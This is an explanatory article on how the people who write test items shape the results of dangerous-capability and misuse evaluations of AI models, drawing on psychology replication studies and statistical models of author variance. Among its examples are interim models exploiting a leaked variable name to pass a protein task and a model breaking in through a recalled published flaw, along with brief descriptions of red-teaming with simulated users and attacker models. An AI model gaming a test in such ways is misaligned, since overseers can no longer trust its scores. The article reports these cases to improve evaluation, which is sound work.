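# How author-built test sets threaten the validity of dangerous capability evaluations

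## What dangerous capability evaluations measure and who writes their items

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run them before releasing a model, often with help from contractors and research institutes, and use the results to decide what protections the model needs. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer in text and can now carry out long tasks with software tools.

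The tests come in two kinds. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, so evaluators often run it on a version without safeguards. A misuse evaluation tests whether a model with its safeguards on complies with harmful requests. The results can differ, because a model may know how to assist an attack but refuse every request to do so, or comply with every request but give useless advice. Practitioners do not always distinguish the two. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop that people often use "red-teaming" (attacking a model to make it misbehave) and "capability elicitation" (finding out what it can do) interchangeably.

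Both kinds of evaluation consist of items. An item is one question, prompt, task or scenario, and the item set is all the items used to produce a reported result. Evaluators want to draw a conclusion about a much wider target domain, such as every situation in which a model might help a novice acquire a pathogen. They cannot test the whole domain, so somebody chooses or writes a small number of items to represent it. The author effect is the part of a score that would change if someone else had written items for the same purpose.

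### From a threat model to a decision

Companies use the results in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve of these. Frameworks typically set thresholds of capability or risk and list protections. Ideally, a framework requires a model that reaches a given threshold to have protections of a given strength.

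Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a full example of how a threat model leads to test items. A system card is the safety report that accompanies a release, and the two names refer to one underlying model, with more safeguards around Fable. A threat model describes who might do what harm with the model's help. In the threat model Anthropic calls CB-1, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, get significant help in making and using a chemical or biological weapon. To test for this, Anthropic worked with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two contractors, Deloitte and Signature Science, on two long virology tasks. In each, the model must design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from end to end. The model tended to refuse such work, so several CB-1 scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" version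 with the refusal training removed.

A scorer, meaning a person, program or model together with its rubric, then decides which responses count as successes. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable capability, and the model scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. Based on these scores, its other tests and the reports of human experts, Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold. It applied the matching protections, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time, a bug bounty and security against theft of the model.

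The lower score is one hundredth above the mark, on one task. Another team given the same brief would be unlikely to write a task that produced such a similar score. This mattered little here because Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities and had the protections in place. A difference of a few hundredths due to who wrote the task would matter far more for the first model to come near a threshold.

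The misuse tests in the same system card start from Anthropic's Usage Policy, which lists prohibited uses. For longer conversations, in-house policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics. An older Claude model writes the user's messages to that specification, the tested model replies, and a scorer judges the whole conversation against a rubric for that area of risk. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), the new model did worse on biological weapons than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The claude.ai system prompt and Anthropic's other production safeguards helped close the gap, and the company released the model with both in place. Anthropic also rewrote part of the system prompt before launch because of what reviewers found in conversations about self-harm.

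Moving from a score to a decision takes a good deal of judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had "Critical" cyber capability, a level defined in OpenAI's own framework. By the release in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had concluded that the model meets the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions. This discretion lets experts discount an item set they distrust, but it also prevents outsiders from working out how much a lopsided item set affected the outcome.

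### What an item looks like

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of biology tasks that SecureBio built and several AI companies use, includes a harmless capability item. The model must write a Python program that makes a laboratory robot carry out Gibson assembly, a standard method of joining pieces of DNA. It may search the web and test its program in the manufacturer's simulator. An automatic scorer then checks whether the code runs, the incubation is right and the robot would move the correct volumes of DNA and reagents.

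In one misuse item from Anthropic's tests on influence operations, a simulated user asks for help with the messaging of a social-media campaign, which is legitimate work. The user later asks for a coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories to make the accounts appear independent. The model helped with the messaging but declined the later request. Under the current rubric, even partial help towards the harmful goal counts as a failure.

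### Who writes the items

Company staff write many of the test items. Anthropic's policy experts write some, and OpenAI engineers built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges in which the model must break software modelled on OpenAI's internal systems.

Companies turn to outside specialists when their own staff lack the knowledge. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down laboratory protocols that they had used themselves. The scientists then added realistic mistakes, such as a poor homogenisation technique, and described the failed result. This produced 156 questions, three for each of 52 protocols. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, became the indicative threshold. Astra scored 48.44%. Comparing a model with people on the same questions partly corrects for unusually hard or easy questions, but only if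 the questions are hard for people and models for the same reasons. An equally skilled scientist may get a question about a colleague's personal protocol wrong because they do the procedure differently.

Crowdworkers and contest entrants supply attack prompts in bulk. OpenAI tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from the Arena run by Gray Swan, a company that holds public contests to break AI models. Using a few specialists instead of a crowd changes what gets tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, compares fifty testers who each spend an hour across many types of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single type. The larger group covers more of the domain, while the experts produce items hard enough to tell robust models apart.

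Outside institutes often bring their own item sets. SecureBio's tests of virology knowledge appear in the system cards of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and the model solved 86. Other items come from public benchmarks, which anyone can run. ExploitBench, which Anthropic and OpenAI both use, tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. Its makers selected their material from a public record rather than inventing it, but their selection could still introduce a substantial author effect.

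Most recently, models have started to write test items. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to get past the safeguards of its earlier models, and took half of the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. People still write the attackers' instructions and choose their target models. OpenAI also takes items from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

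### Four kinds of validity

Researchers call a conclusion valid when the test supports it, and they distinguish several ways in which the support can fail.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items represent the target domain. Authors weaken it when they write only the cases that come readily to mind. Anthropic's former test of influence operations covered fake accounts, bot networks and simulated grassroots campaigns. Its replacement adds manipulation that looks like ordinary work, such as debugging code or editing copy. A model could have passed the old test while helping freely with this kind of manipulation.

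A test's construct is the property it is meant to measure, and the test has construct validity if its scores reflect that property. If an author writes only harmful requests and counts refusals, a model that refuses to discuss any sensitive subject will get a perfect score. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that this counts over-refusal as robustness. The author can fix this by adding benign requests on the same subjects. Anthropic does so across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones.

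A test has internal validity if the score came about for the reason the evaluator gives. In one test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were real binders. Some interim versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because whoever built the task had left "single_true" in a variable name. Any gain in score from that hint would have looked like knowledge of biochemistry.

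Results have external validity if they hold outside the test. When OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a web browser, the model produced a working exploit in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. The flawed item had led to the right answer, but nobody could have known this without the second run. Items can also understate what happens in practice. Liu and colleagues had an OpenAI model control a real laboratory robot, and all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a better rate than in simulation. They suspect the difference arose because a human assistant kept returning error messages until the program ran. Three attempts with one commercial kit are thin evidence, but comparing simulated results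 with real ones is the right kind of check.

### False reassurance and false alarm

Invalid test items can understate a danger, which can lead a company to release a model with too little protection, or overstate it, which can cost legitimate users access to something useful. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a published set of supposedly harmful prompts that includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request is not dangerous, but it raises a model's attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the scorer judged that the model complied. A single test can also err in both directions. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that slip past the screening of synthesis companies, because the test's automatic scorer may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work in a living cell.

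How much can be learned from a good or bad score depends on how hard the items are compared with the real task. In 2025 OpenAI was considering whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, which would let anyone download and alter it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They then tested it on in-house questions, questions written with a contractor, SecureBio's tests and public hacking challenges. Their simulated networks were simpler than those of real companies, so they took failure as a strong sign that the model lacked skills an attacker would need, but did not take success as proof of danger. The altered model generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be under its "High" risk level, and the results contributed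 to the decision to publish.

Misuse evaluations have the opposite asymmetry. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task probably has a real limit, but withstanding a weak attack is very little evidence that a model would withstand a stronger one. Both inferences depend on the author judging the difficulty correctly, and for gpt-oss a mistake would have been permanent, since nobody can recall published weights.

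When in doubt, companies tend to err on the side of false alarms. Anthropic describes its treatment of CB-1 as conservative, and it accepts that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards will block more harmless requests than those of Opus 5, another recent model. This caution is sensible, but it cannot help with a danger that none of the test items cover.

### Why evaluators write their own

One reason evaluators write their own tests despite these hazards is that public material ends up in training data. OpenAI suspects that Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and broke in through that. OpenAI then built a private version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff.

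Some content is also too dangerous to publish. OpenAI tests its safeguards with three detailed biological attack scenarios, which it shares only with selected outsiders because it considers them information hazards. An author who had to publish every item would have to leave out the details that make a scenario realistic.

Few people can write such items, because an author must know the laboratory work and must often be cleared to think about its misuse. Even finding experts to take the tests is slow. Liu and colleagues paid $200 a task to biologists who could also program, and after 175 hours of work had between nine and thirteen usable results for each of three tasks. Tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI is already considering retiring TroubleshootingBench because models may soon be too good for it to distinguish between them.

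Writing items in-house is often the only way to get a test that is both fresh and realistic, but it means that a small group of people produces much of the evidence. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied tests of viral-shell design to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio's virology questions inform both companies' risk assessments. When the two companies reach similar conclusions about biology, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap in a shared supplier's items would affect both sets of results.

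## What psychology found when different researchers wrote the materials

In the 2010s, psychologists learned that many of their published results did not recur when other researchers repeated the experiments, a problem that became known as the replication crisis. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 36% of the repeats did, and effects across all the repeats were on average half the size of the originals.

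The Collaboration reused the original materials where it could get them. This is a good way to check whether a result was a fluke, but it doesn't show whether the result depends on the materials. If a questionnaire has odd wording, everyone who borrows it will tend to get the same odd answer. Measuring how much the wording matters requires several people to write materials for the same question without seeing each other's work. Two large projects have since done this, and their results give some idea of how large an author effect can be.

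### Fifteen teams, five hypotheses

For *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), Landy, Jia and colleagues recruited 15 teams, ranging from lone researchers to groups of five and from graduate students to full professors. They gave the teams five questions, each based on a finding that was unpublished when the project began:

- Do people admit to having automatic prejudices?
- Do negotiators who open with an extreme offer lose the other side's trust?
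- Do people morally admire someone who keeps working after coming into money?
- Do people object more to performance-enhancing drugs when the sport's own authorities ban them than when the law does?
- Does happiness go with a tendency to judge actions by moral rules instead of by their consequences?

The organisers did not tell the teams how the original researchers had tested each question or what they had found. Up to 13 teams contributed materials for each question, which made 64 sets in total, including the originals. About 7,500 people then completed the studies online, each randomly assigned to one team's version of every study. The organisers later repeated the studies with another 7,500 people recruited through a different survey firm. Because assignment was random, differences in results between versions that exceeded sampling error almost certainly came from the materials.

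The differences were large. Different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions for four of the five hypotheses in the first sample and three of the five in the second. Psychologists often measure the size of an effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, and by convention they call 0.2 small. The narrowest range of results, for the question about drugs in the second sample, ran from -0.37 to +0.26. In the first sample, chance could account for 1% to 24% of the variation, depending on the hypothesis.

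On a conference poster about the project, Landy and colleagues counted the results for each question. Of 13 sets of materials on prejudice, seven significantly supported the hypothesis and five significantly contradicted it. Of the sets on needless work, ten supported that hypothesis and one contradicted it. A single team studying prejudice could therefore have published either result in good faith.

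When Landy and colleagues pooled all the versions from both samples, two hypotheses held up: extreme offers reduced trust (d = 0.82) and needless work earned moral praise (d = 0.29). The other three effects were zero or close to it, but all five original findings replicated when participants saw the original materials. The original prejudice questionnaire, for example, asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings they could not prevent, and most agreed. In hindsight, the organisers thought that qualifiers like "sometimes", and combining two ideas in one statement, might have nudged people towards agreeing. Other teams' questions did not produce the same overall agreement, a difference that repeating the study with the original questionnaire would not have revealed.

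The effects of the materials were also stable. Across the 64 sets, the effect sizes in the two samples had a correlation of 0.92, so sets that produced an unusual result in the first sample generally did so again in the second.

Landy and colleagues found no sign that the unusual answers came from weaker researchers, which suggests that evaluators can't solve the problem just by hiring better ones. A team that got a large effect on one question was no more likely than any other team to get one on the next. Materials that outside scientists rated as more informative tended to support the original hypotheses more (a correlation of 0.31), but removing the 18 lowest-rated sets made little difference to the overall results.

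The project probably understated how much authors differ, because the organisers found the teams through their own professional networks and allowed only short online questionnaires. This ruled out laboratory experiments, videos and actors.

They also asked 141 scientists to predict the result of each study from its materials, method and sample size. The average predictions correlated at 0.71 with the actual effect sizes and at 0.59 with whether a study would significantly support its hypothesis. The forecasters succeeded partly by recognising which hypotheses were plausible, but they could also tell, less reliably, which team's version of a given hypothesis would produce the larger effect. They badly underestimated how much the results would vary. The actual effects had a standard deviation of 0.56, against 0.10 for the average predictions, although averaging many people's guesses always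 narrows their range somewhat.

### Forty-five experiments on competition

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which many more researchers designed experiments to answer the same question, whether competition affects moral behaviour. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. Every experiment used real money, avoided deception and compared a group that competed with one that did not. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs, about 400 to each.

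The teams tested the question in very different ways. In one experiment, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and the team measured how much they exaggerated. In another, participants moved sliders on a screen, either with no incentive or in competition for a £10 prize, and then chose how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third team awarded symbolic medals for performance and then let players add to or reduce each other's money.

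Overall, competition made behaviour very slightly worse, with a d of about -0.09. When the organisers analysed every experiment the same way, seven showed a significant negative effect at the 5% threshold, two showed a significant positive effect and 36 showed no significant effect.

Huber and colleagues also calculated how much a single experiment can reveal. Testing only 400 people per design gave an average standard error of 0.108. The true effects of the different designs had a standard deviation of 0.169, about 1.6 times as large. The combined uncertainty is √(0.108² + 0.169²), or about 0.20. A researcher who picked one of these designs at random would have a 95% chance of getting a result between -0.48 and +0.31, a range that includes moderate effects in both directions. Testing an unlimited number of people would narrow the range only to between -0.42 and +0.25, because the true effects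 would still differ between designs.

Nobody could identify the unusual designs by inspection. Before the data came in, each team rated the quality of ten of the other teams' designs, and these ratings explained almost none of the variation in results. The organisers also sorted the designs by the type of moral behaviour, whether winners received money, and whether behaving badly helped a participant win. Together, these three features explained at most 6.4% of the variation. Uneven dropout between the two groups may have slightly exaggerated the differences between designs, but most of the variation remained after the organisers adjusted for it.

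The true effects varied less across these designs than across those of Landy and colleagues, where the standard deviation averaged about 0.4 for the four hypotheses measured in the same units. The stricter rules about money and deception may be the reason, but the hypotheses also differed. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, though it gives some support to the idea that stricter instructions make authors' results more alike.

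The 45 teams were arguably not answering the same question, since lying about a score and giving to charity are different behaviours that competition may affect differently. But researchers on this subject routinely run one specific experiment and draw a conclusion about morality in general. A well-known earlier study, presented as a test of whether markets erode moral values, found that more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. An evaluator who writes three scenarios and reports on a model's "biological risk" generalises in a similar way. If the conclusion is meant to cover the whole target domain, variation across that domain is part of its uncertainty.

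### When one example stands for a category

Both projects measured how much results vary between authors. In some studies, the choice of materials also makes it impossible to tell what caused the result. Psychologists had known about this problem for decades when *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) explained why researchers in the field kept overlooking it.

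Suppose a man and a woman each ask hundreds of strangers for directions, and the strangers help the man more often. Gender is confounded with other differences between the two, such as voice, height and manner, so a researcher cannot conclude that people are more helpful to men. Wells and Windschitl argue that such a study has in effect a sample of one, however many strangers take part. The remedy is stimulus sampling, which in this case means having many men and many women ask for directions.

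Research on child witnesses shows how this can mislead a whole field. Some studies found that jurors believed children less than adults, some found that jurors believed children more, and others found no difference. Most had filmed one child and one adult reading the same script. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people rate each witness's credibility. The ratings varied far more within each age group than between the groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier studies had mostly compared individuals rather than age groups.

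Using a single example per category can even make a real difference appear reversed. Wells and Windschitl call this a diametrical error, and calculated how often it would happen if adults really were more credible than children on average. A study of one child and one adult would point the wrong way 10.7% of the time if the two groups' scores overlapped by 50%, and nearly 23% of the time if they overlapped by 71%. Recruiting more jurors would make the wrong answer more likely to be statistically significant. With two children and two adults, if there is no real difference between the groups, both children will still outscore both adults, or the reverse, a third of the time.

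Experts often miss the problem. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists and students a description of the directions study and asked them to identify any flaws. Fewer than 15% of the psychology faculty pointed out that the study needed more men and women when the description referred to a "male accomplice" and a "female accomplice", but 63% did when it gave the two people's names. The category labels apparently made one man or woman seem enough to represent all men or all women. An evaluator can make the same mistake by writing one biology scenario and one hacking scenario, labeling them "bio" and "cyber", and concluding from the scores that a model is more dangerous in biology.

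### Authors who expect a particular result

Landy's and Huber's teams worked from neutral questions, so they had little reason to aim for a particular answer. Most researchers write materials to test their own predictions. If they have some sense of how each item will turn out, they can slant the materials towards those predictions, perhaps without noticing.

Psychologists who study word recognition measure how quickly people recognise different kinds of words, and they usually choose the words themselves. In *The Potential for Experimenter Bias Effects in Word Recognition Experiments* (2000), Kenneth Forster showed experienced researchers pairs of equally common words and asked which word people would recognise faster. The researchers guessed better than chance. So even if the words in each condition are equally common, a researcher can still fill one list with words that seem quick to recognise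 and the other with words that seem slow.

Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, tested how much the choice of words can change an experiment's result. They used data from 94 people who had tried to identify words spoken over background noise, and analysed 1,081 of those words. Earlier studies had reported that a word was harder to recognise if the words that sounded like it also sounded like each other. Because the researchers knew the results, they could pick two lists of 50 words, closely matched on other properties, that showed a strong effect in this direction, and two equally well-matched lists that showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. They found no significant effect in the full set of words.

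They then had a computer pick 5,000 pairs of matched lists without using the results. Only 105 pairs showed a significant effect of this property, and these were split between the two directions. Blind selection seldom produced a false result, while selection with full knowledge of the answers could produce almost any result. A researcher with the kind of hunches Forster found falls somewhere between these two cases.

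Brent Strickland and Aysu Suben showed in *Experimenter Philosophy* (2012) that people's expectations affect what they write. They randomly gave undergraduates one of two hypotheses about how people talk about the minds of groups, such as companies. The students then wrote sentences that attributed either thoughts and intentions or feelings to a group, and people online rated how natural the sentences sounded. The ratings tended to favour whichever hypothesis the writer had received. The writers never met the raters, so the influence must have passed through the sentences. The study is good evidence that the effect exists, but it covered one topic and used student writers, so it is a poor guide to the effect's size among professionals.

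Researchers can slant their materials just by writing examples that seem natural to them. Landy and colleagues cite an earlier observation that psychologists who think moral judgements are intuitive tend to write simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think they involve reasoning tend to write dilemmas that call for deliberation. Each group then finds support for its own theory.

These experiments point to two problems. Author variation is the difference in results between materials that different people write for the same purpose, with no preferred outcome. Author bias is a shift towards the outcome that an author wants or expects. Both can contribute to an author effect, and researchers cannot tell from one person's item set how much of its score is due to either.

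Variation between authors and bias that they share need different remedies. Averaging across independent authors reduces the variation. With 16 designs like those of Huber and colleagues, the standard deviation due to design would fall from 0.169 to about 0.04. Averaging does not remove a shared bias. Sixteen employees who hope that their company's new model is safe could all write tests that understate its dangers, and sixteen professional red-teamers who build their reputations by breaking models could all write tests that overstate them. Each group's results might agree closely and still be wrong. Withholding the expected answer, as Landy did, reduces bias, but this is harder to arrange in AI testing, where everyone involved usually knows which result would delay a release.

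### From differences to levels

A typical psychology experiment estimates a difference between two conditions, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation often reports a level, such as the 0.81 that Anthropic compared with its mark of 0.80. Some features of an item cancel out in a difference but not in a level. In the puzzle experiment on competition, harder puzzles would have lowered scores in both groups but changed the gap between them much less. If an evaluator writes a harder task, the model's reported score falls.

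Almost all the results described above are differences between conditions, and they still varied widely with the author's choices, because the materials can change how strongly a condition affects people. Levels are open to the same influence and also depend directly on how difficult the author made the items. Author effects may therefore be larger on levels than on differences, though none of these experiments compared the two.

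One suggestive case is the prejudice question in the study by Landy and colleagues. It concerned a level, namely whether people's average agreement was above the neutral midpoint of a scale. The teams' materials split most evenly on this question, seven to five, with a pooled effect of zero. A writer can raise or lower agreement with a statement by making it milder or stronger, much as a writer of test tasks can raise or lower a model's score by giving more or fewer hints.

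Evaluators can sometimes measure a difference instead of an absolute level of capability. Wells and Windschitl point out that an item cannot be confounded with a condition if the same item appears in every condition. Running two models on identical tasks, or one model with and without its safeguards, meets this requirement. So does OpenAI's comparison of Astra with scientists who answered the same troubleshooting questions. The size of the gap may still depend on which items the author wrote, and the comparison does not establish whether a model is dangerous in absolute terms, which a company usually needs to know when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

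The figures from psychology do not translate into points on an AI benchmark. Cohen's d is scaled by how much people differ from one another, and a single model tested repeatedly has no equivalent population. A standard deviation of 0.17 between designs therefore does not mean that a new author would change a model's score by 17 percentage points. The broad questions in these studies may also have given authors more freedom than a detailed threat model would.

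The reasoning about sample size does apply to capability evaluations. Running a model a thousand times on one author's tasks reduces the random error in its score on those tasks, just as recruiting more people would have done for a single experiment on competition. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what another author's tasks would have shown. An evaluator could estimate that uncertainty by copying Landy's design, giving several teams the same brief, keeping them apart, and running the model on everything they write. This would be easier than in psychology, where the organisers needed 15,000 people because each could complete only a few studies. One model can attempt every team's tasks, so the main difficulty would be finding enough qualified authors.

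## From one author's items to a general claim: the statistics

Evaluators often report a score with a margin of error, for example 30% plus or minus 6 points. The margin estimates how much the score would vary by chance, so its size depends on which sources of chance the evaluator includes. The model might answer the same question differently on a second run, the same author could have written different questions, or a different author could have written the test. A margin that ignores the choice of author is too narrow for a claim about how the model would score on other authors' tests.

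### The fixed-effect fallacy

Language researchers faced this problem in the 1960s. They would show a group of people a list of nouns and a list of verbs, find a difference in their reactions, and draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Their statistics accounted for variation among people but not among words. The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman objected in 1964 that many such studies had "little scientific point" if their conclusions held only for the words used. In 1973 Herbert Clark named the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

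A statistical model treats cases as a fixed effect if the researcher cares only about those cases, and as a random effect if they are a sample from a larger population that the researcher wants to describe. The fallacy is to treat the words as fixed in the calculation but as a sample in the conclusion. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates it with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. One says that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other says that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. The standard analysis supports only the first, but almost any researcher would choose the second.

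If everyone sees the same few words, recruiting more participants can make a false difference look more certain, as recruiting more jurors would have done in the studies of child witnesses. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderate variation between words or pictures, and compared the standard analysis with one that allowed for that variation. Allowing for it reduced the standardised effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

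In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. They found that in extreme cases the standard tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should, which means at least half the time for a test with a nominal 5% error rate.

The usual remedy is a mixed model, which contains both fixed and random effects. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) describes how to use one for experiments in which a sample of people respond to a sample of stimuli. The difference the researcher wants to test is fixed, while participants and stimuli are both random. The model estimates how much responses vary from one stimulus to the next and widens the margin of error to match. Older methods made it awkward to treat both as random, and Judd and colleagues think this is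 partly why psychologists had ignored decades of warnings.

However, no analysis can make up for having too few stimuli. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, the chance of detecting a real effect typically does not approach 100% even as the number of participants goes to infinity. The article cites research on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. That research relied almost entirely on one set of decision problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

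In AI testing, repeated runs or slight variants of a question are treated like extra participants. Mirzadeh and colleagues built the GSM-Symbolic benchmark by changing the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics questions to make 50 variants of each. They tested 25 language models, found consistently lower scores on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of those models. They treated the 100 original questions as a random effect, since 50 variants of a hard question are all likely to be hard. Only eight models then showed a statistically significant change. The other twelve may still have done slightly worse on the variants, since 100 questions are too few to rule out a small drop, but the data could not support a claim about language models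 in general.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have contained.

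Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using results from 22 language models on three public benchmarks. The usual method reports the average score, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that this gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns only the existing questions, so their varying difficulty adds no uncertainty, and only how consistently the model answers each one remains to be estimated.

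On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This can happen when one model reliably beats another on a handful of questions. Rerunning both models on the same questions will confirm the lead, but a new set might not contain any questions that favour the same model. A company that wants to know which of two models is more dangerous in practice needs to compare their generalized accuracy.

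The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which apply the remedy of Judd and colleagues to right-or-wrong answers. They require more assumptions than a simple average, but give narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy when those assumptions hold. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models tested averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they answered each question more consistently than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the table task and from repeated runs on the fallacy task.

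The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is, which can help evaluators find faulty ones. For GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Because the labels were not predictions about language models, this result does not directly test whether authors can predict what models will find hard. It still gives reason to doubt any evaluation that relies on an author's sense of difficulty, as OpenAI's did when it treated failure on simplified networks as evidence that gpt-oss lacked an attacker's skills.

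Generalized accuracy covers "similar" questions, and an evaluator has to decide what counts as similar. If one person wrote all the items, the usual margin of error accounts for how the score might change if that person wrote more items, but not for how it might change if someone else wrote them.

### Adding the author to the formula

Suppose that A authors work independently from the same brief and each writes n items. Every author has a long-run success rate, meaning the rate the model would reach if that author went on writing items forever. One author's rate might be 20% because they write demanding tasks, while another's might be 40%. The author variance is the variance of these long-run rates. The within-author variance is the variance of individual results around their own author's rate. The variance of the overall score is then:

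variance = author variance / A + within-author variance / (A × n)

The standard error is the square root of this figure. More items from the same authors reduce only the second term, and reducing the first requires more authors.

If a model succeeds on 30% of items overall, and its long-run success rates on different authors' items have a standard deviation of 0.10 (10 percentage points), the variance between authors is 0.10² = 0.01. When each result is a success or a failure, the total variance is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, which leaves 0.20 within authors. With 200 items, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.21/200) = 0.032. If one author wrote all the items, the correct standard error is √(0.01 + 0.20/200) = 0.105, more than three times as large. If ten authors wrote 20 items each, it is √(0.01/10 + 0.20/200) = 0.045.

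The margins below are 95% margins, 1.96 times the standard error, in percentage points.

| Authors | Items each | Total items | Standard error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.105 | ±21 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.100 | ±20 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.077 | ±15 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.055 | ±11 |
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 0.050 | ±10 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.045 | ±9 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.032 | ±6 |

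Eight authors writing 20 items each give a margin of about 10 points. With a single author, the margin stays at about 20 points or more, however many items they write. The usual formula is correct only in the last row, where a different person writes every item. 200 items by one author give about as much information about the overall rate as 19 items each written by a different author.

This could change a decision. A company might plan to add protections unless it can be confident that a model's true success rate is below 50%. The usual formula gives a range of 24% to 36%, which would suggest that it can skip them. But if one author wrote all the items, the range is 9% to 51%, so the company could not rule out a rate above its limit. If ten authors wrote them, the range is 21% to 39%, which is entirely below the limit.

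Running the model more times on the same items barely reduces the standard error. Suppose the within-author variance is 0.20, with 0.05 coming from the model's inconsistency on the same item and 0.15 from differences between items. Running all 200 of one author's items a thousand times would practically eliminate the inconsistency, but the standard error would fall only from 0.105 to 0.104. An evaluator who mistook the 200,000 results for independent observations would calculate a standard error of 0.001 and report the score to within a fifth of a percentage point.

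The best number of items per author depends on how much an author costs relative to an item. If recruiting and briefing an author costs as much as writing c items, a fixed budget gives the most precise result when each author writes √(c × within-author variance / author variance) items. In this example, the within-author variance is 20 times the author variance, so each author should write 20 items if an author costs as much as 20 items, and ten if an author costs as much as five.

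### Measuring the author variance

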